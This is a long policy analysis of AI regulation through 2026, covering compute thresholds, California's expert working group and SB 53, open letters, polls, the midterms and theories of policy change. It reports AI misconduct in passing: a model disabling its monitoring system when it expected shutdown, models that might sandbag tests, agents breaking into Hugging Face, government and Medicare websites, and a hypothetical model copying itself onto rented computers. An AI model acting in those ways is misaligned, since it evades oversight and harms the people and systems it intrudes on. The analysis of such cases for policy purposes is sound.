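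None of the thresholds counts the computing used for inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). In the paper's hypothetical example, an ability needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. The developer or user would have to pay for the extra computing with every answer, which would deter the operator of a popular chatbot much more than an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

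*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. This would measure what a model can do better than training compute alone, but it would be a poor legal test. A developer can't know in advance how much inference compute its customers will use, and the same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not for another.

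Developers can also stay below a training threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version of the Act Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled copies of frontier models if the copies cost more than $5 million to make. The amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law removed that clause.

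### Should the threshold go up or down?

Much of the pressure has been to raise the thresholds over time, although the worked example suggests lowering them. The largest training runs use about five times more computing power each year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so ordinary models will eventually pass a threshold that only the most advanced ones used to reach. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep".

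The two sides want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models should rise about fivefold a year, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should, by Ho's best guess, fall about tenfold a year. Starting from 10²⁶, the two thresholds would be 50 times apart after one year.

California chose to keep its legal threshold at the frontier. Its lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment pointed to DeepSeek's latest models as a possible example. They fell below California's threshold, yet CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

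### Ways to revise a rule

| Method | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the EU threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months; the period for objections alone is three months and can double | Technical progress, such as better algorithms or hardware | No; still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026 |
| Designating a single model in the EU | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel | No fixed period | Criteria such as benchmark results and number of users | No publicly known case |
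| California's yearly review | The Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | A yearly report, then a bill | Research, technical standards and comments from companies and others | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| The classified US test | The Treasury, NSA and CISA set the threshold; the NSA's director applies it | Whenever the agencies update it | Results on hacking tasks | No publicly known designation |
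| If-then conditions | Whoever writes them; under SB 53, the developer | As soon as a result arrives | Tests of specific abilities | Yes, in developers' own safety frameworks |
| Expiry date | The legislature, by renewing the law or letting it lapse | On a fixed date | None required | Only in proposals |

The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold, even though it has the power to act quickly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. An internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.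 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change two days after the Mythos announcement, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

California's review is slower because the Department of Technology can only advise legislators. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* describes amendments that would have let a new state body itself update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Under SB 53, if legislators acted on the first report in 2027, their changes would normally take effect in January 2028. If the computing needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, it would by then be about 180 times lower than when Newsom signed the law. New York's new office will not have to recommend updates until its first annual report, due in 2028.

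The US test measures what a model can do, so cheaper training and longer reasoning don't make it outdated in the same way. It was also the only one of these methods that a government created after Mythos. But it covers only hacking, and developers take part voluntarily.

If-then conditions could extend this approach to other dangers and give it legal force. For example, if a model can complete a simulated network attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts, a law might require its developer to give hospitals and power companies early access to it. SB 53 uses a weaker version, in which large developers define the dangerous abilities themselves and explain how they will respond.

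It is difficult to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 3 successes in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would still miss it about one time in six. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, the chance of missing it drops below 2%, but the test costs ten times as much. More attempts would not help if the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

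Expiry dates are the least precise way to update a threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would expire after seven years. Even if the computing needed for a given ability fell only threefold each year, it would fall about 2,200-fold in that time, so an expiry date this distant can't keep a compute threshold current. It can make legislators reconsider a law that has failed, but a deadlocked legislature could also let a useful law lapse.

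### Discretion, secrecy and uncertainty

Officials who can move a threshold can also use it to favour or punish particular companies. The French and German lobbying shows this worry is reasonable. The EU limits the danger by giving Parliament and the Council a veto and by listing criteria for designation. A fixed threshold still leaves officials discretion. In June, when the Commerce Department thought Anthropic's models were dangerous, it improvised with export law, which gave the company less protection than a designation procedure would have.

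A government could answer much of the objection to secrecy by publishing the abilities it tests for and keeping only the tasks secret, as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam paper.

The strongest objection to tests of ability is that a developer may not know whether a rule applies until it has paid to train the model. Joining the US scheme is voluntary, but McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that it could become a standard of care, meaning the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. A developer that skipped the test might then face lawsuits, even though it was not allowed to see the pass mark.

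Frequent revisions also add to the confusion when each state has its own definition. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. The foundation wants states to follow common national and international standards. California's review must align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, but Congress has not yet written one.

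LawAI accepts that any threshold will become obsolete and wants laws to allow quick, regular updates. For now, it prefers thresholds that combine compute with other measures over thresholds based on the developer. One option is to set a fairly low compute threshold for cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and then use the test results to decide which developers face the expensive ones. Companies could then plan ahead, and a badly set compute threshold would cost them less.

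A lower threshold would still miss a dangerous model trained below it. Officials could designate such a model once they learned what it could do, but they could not recall copies of the weights if the developer had already published them.

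## Whose expert advice has changed policy?

Few officials can judge a model's test results or choose a compute threshold without help, so governments rely on advisers. The best documented case of advice turning into law is California's SB 53, which repeats parts of an expert report almost word for word. Elsewhere, governments have often done something similar to what experts had advised, which is much weaker evidence of influence.

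### What advisers offer and what they want

| Adviser | What they can offer | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Results from models the public can't use yet | Larger budgets, and continued access from developers |
| Security agencies | Secret intelligence about attackers | Wider powers, such as the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 |
| Chief scientists and White House advisers | Regular contact with the country's leader | Influence, and sometimes a later job in industry |
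| Academics | Research with fewer commercial ties | Funding, computing power and reputation |
| Developers | The most detailed knowledge of their own models | Rules that suit their products or burden their rivals |
| Think tanks | Policies that officials can adopt quickly | Influence, and donors who like their conclusions |
| Campaign groups | Attention to risks that companies may play down | Donations and publicity |

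AISI's warnings to the British prime minister strengthen its case for more money, but they could still be accurate. Knowing an adviser's interests mainly helps officials decide which claims to check first.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes three proposals that company heads published within two weeks in July 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Each proposal would benefit its proposer's company. Developers would probably have a say in a standards body they paid for, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and controls on distillation would protect Anthropic from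 cheaper imitators.

It can be hard to tell whose advice prevailed, even within one administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called Executive Order 14409 "a fairly major win for the safety contingent", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But David Sacks, who was on the other side of the argument, reportedly secured the order's voluntary framework and its clause against licensing.

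### The California working group

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that safety rules should rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three people to lead a group to advise him: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Her opposition probably made the group's advice easier for the bill's other opponents to accept.

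The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each sending at least a quarter of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the final recommendations in June and took no position on any bill. Much of its evidence came from history, including cases of energy and tobacco companies that knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. It also cited tests of recent models, including one in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in 5% of cases when testers led it to expect a shutdown. The group added more evidence of this kind after the draft, so findings about improving models reached legislators through the report.

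SB 53 originally dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that drew on the report's recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors.

| Recommendation of June 2025 | SB 53 as Newsom signed it | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish their safety practices and pre-release tests | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Yes |
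| Make companies publish more about where training data comes from and how people use models | No such duty | No |
| Have independent outsiders assess risks, and protect researchers who do so | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no audits and no protection for researchers | Mostly not |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for employees who deal with safety risks | Partly |
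| Require developers to report incidents, let users report them too, and start with a narrow list of harms | All three | Yes |
| Review the list often, and consider letting an agency widen it | A yearly summary of incidents; only legislators can change the list | Partly |
| Don't rely on training compute alone, or on ordinary measures of company size | Compute decides which models count; revenue decides which developers have the heaviest duties | Mostly not |
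| Make thresholds easy to update | The Department of Technology recommends changes; legislators decide | Partly |

The law's wording is unusually direct evidence that experts influenced it. Bommasani and colleagues advised anyone choosing a threshold to consider how early developers can know that a rule covers them, how simple the measurement is and whether outsiders can verify the measurement. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, requires the Department of Technology to consider the same three things in the same order. Legislators also copied several of the group's principles into the law's opening findings. One principle named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency, and legislators kept that sentence but left out third-party evaluations.

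In July, a committee added yearly outside audits from 2030 to SB 53, specifically to carry out the expert group's advice, which Governor Newsom had requested (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). Lawmakers had removed the audits by September. A later California Assembly analysis lists their removal among changes meant to satisfy opponents, along with the loss of protection for contractors and of the attorney general's power to update the law's scope. Adam Billen, a supporter of the bill, told a hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties, according to CalMatters.

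Most of the recommendations that legislators kept required little extra work from the leading developers, which already published safety frameworks. Legislators dropped several that would have let outsiders check those companies' claims.

Opponents of SB 53 also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups accurately quoted its warning that rules based on company size could miss small developers with risky models, such as China's DeepSeek. Each side can find support in a long report with many principles, so a citation alone is poor evidence that the advice changed anyone's mind.

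The group also shares some responsibility for a weakness that became obvious in 2026, when California's list of reportable incidents was too narrow to require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. The group had advised starting with a narrow list, so that minor reports would not bury serious ones, and widening it as officials learned more. But legislators made the final list narrower than the July version, which might have covered the attack because it included loss of control that damaged property. They also gave no agency the power to widen the list. A few weeks after the signing, Singer, who had been one of the report's two lead writers, and Phillips-Robins warned in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the high bar for reporting could leave governments with less information about future harms.

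California might have passed a transparency law without the group. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the same month as the report, and MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's draft principles resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed. The group clearly shaped the wording of SB 53, but it probably mattered more politically, because it let Newsom sign a safety bill after rejecting an earlier one, on the advice of experts he had chosen.

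### Influence that is harder to show

Researchers had been offering governments advice for years before Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes many proposed frameworks that legislators were too slow to adopt, which left the White House to improvise. California's experts had an advantage over most of these researchers because the governor had asked for their advice and a senator had a bill ready to put it in.

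The International AI Safety Report is the most authoritative summary of the science, but it doesn't recommend particular policies, so there are no recommendations to compare with laws. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 uses the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and quotes its account of the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, also reviewed the working group's draft. The report gave legislators a clear way to describe their problem, but no clause of SB 53 obviously comes from it.

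The effect of developers' private briefings about Mythos is even harder to assess. Anthropic discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials, and within weeks the administration was considering an executive order. But the content of those talks is not public, and officials could also read Anthropic's announcement and AISI's test results. Anthropic chose when to start the talks, and Transformer quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit, as saying that the company had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

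Officials do not always believe developers. In June, they restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning, rejecting Amodei's argument that the model's flaw was narrow.

Open letters are public, so readers can at least compare what experts asked for with what happened next. On 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 14 other signatories, mostly from campaign groups, think tanks and research organisations, wrote to President Trump about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They called the attack a "warning shot" and asked for an investigation with independent auditors. They also wanted clear rules on disclosing internal capabilities and incidents, testing models before release and overseeing the release of dangerous ones.

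Two later measures resemble parts of the letter. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September recommends outside auditors, and on 9 October the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. No public evidence connects either measure to the letter. The investigation does not appear to have happened.

Other letters in 2026 had mixed results:

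- In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested making federal contracts depend on pre-release evaluation and using the Defense Production Act to require reports on cyber and weapons risks. Trump's June order did neither.
- In June, cybersecurity experts and executives asked the Commerce Department to lift its restrictions on Anthropic and adopt a more transparent, scientific process. The news agency UNB counted more than 100 signatories. Commerce lifted the restrictions 16 days later but published no criteria for imposing them again.
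- On 24 July, a letter in favour of open-weight models appeared, which 235 companies signed by the count of Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The White House testing framework, finished about a week later, left those models out, though officials had probably written most of it already.
- On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that these tools would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. In September, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.
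- On 9 September, 28 groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. The ARI letter warned that sharing it only with the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The framework was still secret a month later.

The two letters whose requests were mostly met asked for fewer restrictions, and their signatories included large companies. The letters asking for new duties or more openness mostly failed. Six letters are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that experts do best when they recommend something officials are already inclined to do.

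It is too early to tell whether the 18 November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" will change policy. The Next Web reported that its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, counted more than 1,000 within a week. Such broad support may attract attention, but a verdict on one company is less useful to legislators than a proposed rule would be.

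### Do legislators respond to expertise?

Experiments on this question are rare. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the message offered a story or expert information, and found that the two kinds of message drew about the same engagement.

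Because the study was randomized, it provides better evidence than a comparison of letters and later events. But it measured legislators' attention rather than their votes, and they may listen more carefully to experts once they have a bill to write. The finding helps explain why campaigners emphasized the Hugging Face attack so heavily, since it was a vivid story as well as evidence about what models can do.

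### Depending on developers

Governments often get both their facts and their advice from the companies they might regulate. Ziosi acknowledges that frontier developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise. They have not shared it freely. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index of how much major developers disclosed in 2024. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for their models' effects on society. A company can therefore tell officials about the dangers that support the case for the rules it prefers and leave out others.

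Elected politicians can know less than AI companies about the government's own policy. On 4 August, White House officials briefed developers on the finished testing framework. The same day, Senator Mark Warner's office published *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), in which five Democratic senators asked the administration how it was judging models.

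Those who defend taking advice from AI developers usually say that few other people have the knowledge. Officials who ignored developers would probably write worse rules, and developers sometimes support rules that bind them. Anthropic backed SB 53, for example, but it said the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, so the law required little change from the company.

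Experts also move between advising governments and working for AI developers. Cuéllar, who co-led the California group, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, the former White House adviser, is at OpenAI. Cuéllar moved after SB 53 had passed, and his move does not show that his earlier advice was biased. Still, governments have few people to choose from when they want an adviser who understands frontier models and has no ties to a developer.

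Officials can depend less on developers by getting advice on what the rules should be from people with less at stake. Developers still have to supply many of the facts, and SB 53 lets California fine large ones for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Outside advisers need access to models, but some companies' terms of service forbid independent safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Some respondents to the California draft objected that outside evaluation was too immature, with few agreed standards. That is a fair reason to delay compulsory audits, but researchers can't develop better methods if companies threaten to ban them for testing models. The working group endorsed the idea of a safe harbor, which would have cost the state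 very little, but SB 53 does not include one.

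## Which political and economic pressures speed up or block revision?

Expert advice on AI has succeeded mostly where officials were already inclined to follow it. Voters, companies, banks and rivalry with China all affect what officials are inclined to do. In 2026 most American voters wanted stricter rules, the White House mostly resisted them, and money from the AI industry funded election campaigns on both sides.

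### Three theories of policy change

John Kingdon published his theory of "multiple streams" in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy has a chance when the three meet in a short "policy window". *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later version with two windows, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for adopting it. On Kingdon's account, a gain in AI capability should lead to a new rule only where someone has a proposal ready and leaders want to act.

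Thomas Birkland's theory is about how sudden harm changes policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, whose damage was highly visible, ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less tangible effects and, Birkland concluded, led to less concrete results. The theory predicts that the break-ins of summer 2026, which had real victims, would change policy more than Mythos, which had harmed nobody when Anthropic announced it.

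Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of "punctuated equilibrium" in policy in 1993. They argued that a small group often holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy then barely changes for years, until newcomers break the monopoly. If the theory is right, AI policy should stay stable for long periods and then change greatly, with new bodies in charge and a new way of describing the problem.

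### What voters want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

A Quinnipiac University poll that month found even broader support for rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Some 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Few people would call guardrails unimportant, so the questions that posed a trade-off are more useful. In those, 81% put safety before innovation, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better.

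The polls seem to differ on how important Americans consider competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead, while slightly under half in the AP-NORC poll rated competition with China "extremely" or "very" important. Part of the gap may come from AP-NORC counting only those two answers. About eight in ten gave one of them for keeping AI under human control, well above the share for competition.

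Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before Mythos and the break-ins. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation in October, only six points more than in December 2025. Public opinion therefore can't explain why the White House started planning to vet models in spring 2026 rather than a year earlier.

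Voters also agree more on having rules than on who should write them. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But Navigator's respondents most trusted experts outside both government and industry. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Politicians may respond to only some of these worries. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media attention to AI influenced Congress's agenda when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. That suggests the public puts more pressure on Congress over jobs and electricity bills than over evaluating models before release. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a new local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September.

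### The November elections and campaign money

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November 2026 and won the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result is poor evidence of support for any particular safety law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

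Much of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by these super PACs and the cryptocurrency industry at $250 million, but about $170 million of that was crypto money. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI spending alone at $79 million. Gage's guide, which uses a different tracker, puts it at $72.3 million.

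By Gage's count, more of this money came from groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry's influence ($44.4 million) than from groups that favour light rules ($27.9 million). The largest network favouring light rules, Leading the Future, drew money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, has had significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

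The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry money spent against Bores may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats and lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists. The most expensive of these was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the losing Republican, according to Stan. The Democrats that Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Since Republicans did badly with either network's support, the national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more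 than the money.

The results may still affect how legislators vote, because legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, in the first few months of 2027. On the morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so President Trump could probably still block the bill.

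The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026), who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. But in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because so many different kinds of Democrat won.

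### Banks and AI companies

The Trump administration seems to have responded faster to fear for the banks than to public opinion, since the Treasury was warning bank chiefs within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Officials could easily picture the threat to banks, and the Treasury was already responsible for that industry.

Developers have asked for rules too. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also called for graduated legal limits on AI that does AI research without meaningful human oversight, and for mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents, with a separate protected channel for near misses. These proposals go much further than Executive Order 14409.

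Microsoft has its own interests here. Compulsory testing would most burden the companies with the leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Microsoft also wants providers of computing power to check who rents large amounts of it, and Microsoft is one of the largest providers.

Companies may also support rules because they expect to be regulated anyway. In May, sources at leading developers told Axios that they were working with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". Microsoft published its paper after an election that made strict laws more likely. Such support makes a law easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the companies started the push for it.

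Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé cites, call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence all three of Kingdon's streams. Anthropic did so in 2026. It announced the model that alarmed officials, its chief executive proposed mandatory testing, and it funded a political network that favours regulation. Yet it couldn't stop the Commerce Department from shutting down two of its models, and Brockman was funding the network's opponents.

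### China, growth and investment

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would gain an advantage. Axios reported that the White House saw beating China as an "existential priority" even as it planned to vet new models in May.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short test. China's leading developers are only months behind, so a 30-day wait is a noticeable part of the American lead. But a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one. A year-long pause that China ignored could use up the whole lead.

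Rivalry between the United States and China can also lead to tighter control, as the June order against Anthropic and China's proposed export controls suggest. In each country, fear of the other has tended to block rules that would slow domestic developers and to advance measures that keep technology at home.

Trump has also made AI central to his economic plans, as a source of investment and jobs. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on data centres might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity, according to Hashim. Technology shares fell, and The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq index lost 5.5% on 5 November. Irwin and colleagues attributed the fall to fears of slower construction, though Reuters also mentioned worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. The fear of losing investment is therefore a serious argument against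 banning data centres, but a weak one against pre-release testing, which doesn't stop anyone from building them.

### How the predictions fared

A fair test has to include cases in which models improved, or did damage, and little changed.

| What happened | Was a proposal ready? | Did leaders want to act? | Result for developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers warned in 2025 that new models might help novices make biological weapons (US federal government) | Yes, including a Senate bill for compulsory testing | No | No new duty |
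| Models improved after the veto of SB 1047 (California) | Yes, an expert report and a bill | Yes, if the law was milder | A binding law, SB 53 |
| Anthropic announced Mythos (US federal government) | Yes, voluntary testing already existed | Only on a voluntary basis | An offer of early access, but no duty |
| Anthropic announced Mythos (Britain) | Partly, since officials had begun drafting a bill | No | No AI bill |
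| Models broke into outside systems (US federal government) | Yes, the FRONTIER Act | Some in Congress did, but the president did not | A voluntary accord, and a demand for reports with no stated penalty |
| An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website (Australia) | No, the government had moved away from its 2024 proposal | Yes | A law planned for 2027 |

Kingdon's theory fits these cases best. The one binding law came where there was both a proposal and a willing governor, while Australia has had to start from the beginning because its government was willing but had no current proposal. In two of the cases without a law, the evidence that leaders lacked the will predates Mythos, so that judgment doesn't rest only on hindsight. Trump had opposed regulation since taking office, and British ministers had already delayed their bill for more than a year. The June export order fits the theory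 less well, because nobody had a plan for it and officials adapted an old power in about a day.

Birkland's theory does worse so far. Mythos had harmed nobody, yet within four weeks the White House was considering an executive order. The voluntary accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. One explanation is that stolen credentials are hard to see, so the break-ins resemble the Three Mile Island accident more than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Birkland (1998) also found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. Campaigners called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", while the companies agreed to police themselves in place of new federal rules. Birkland looks for effects over two years, so the theory can't be fully judged on this case until July 2028.

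The evidence for punctuated equilibrium is mixed. After Mythos, the White House treated frontier AI more as a security problem, and the NSA and the Treasury gained power over testing, much as the theory predicts. But developers' federal duties stayed the same, and the binding rules came from slower work in California, New York and Brussels. Governments had also regulated frontier models for only about three years, which is a short time to call an equilibrium. A strict federal law in 2027 would fit the theory much better.

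### Would a worse accident change more?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to build human-level AI, predicts that a serious accident would not be enough to force governments to act, although many people who work on AI policy expect such a "warning shot" to do so. In simplified form, suppose a disaster would cost each side *D*, and that whoever finishes first has a chance *p* of avoiding it. Each side expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *D* whether it wins or its rival does, so a larger *D* gives neither a reason to slow down. If each side thinks its own *p* is higher than its rival's, a frightening accident gives both more reason to hurry.

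In the model, an accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change what winning is worth, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Trump's refusal to slow down fits this prediction, but Dario Amodei's response to the break-ins fits it less well. He promised to slow the development of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claims Journal reports.

The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that campaigners should win supporters before an accident instead of waiting for one. One reply recommends preparing for "windows of opportunity" of any kind, which is close to Kingdon's advice.

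Governments can prepare as well. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises them for relying too much on predicting which threats will come. Its example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. When the White House demanded incident reports in October, it had not named an office to receive them.
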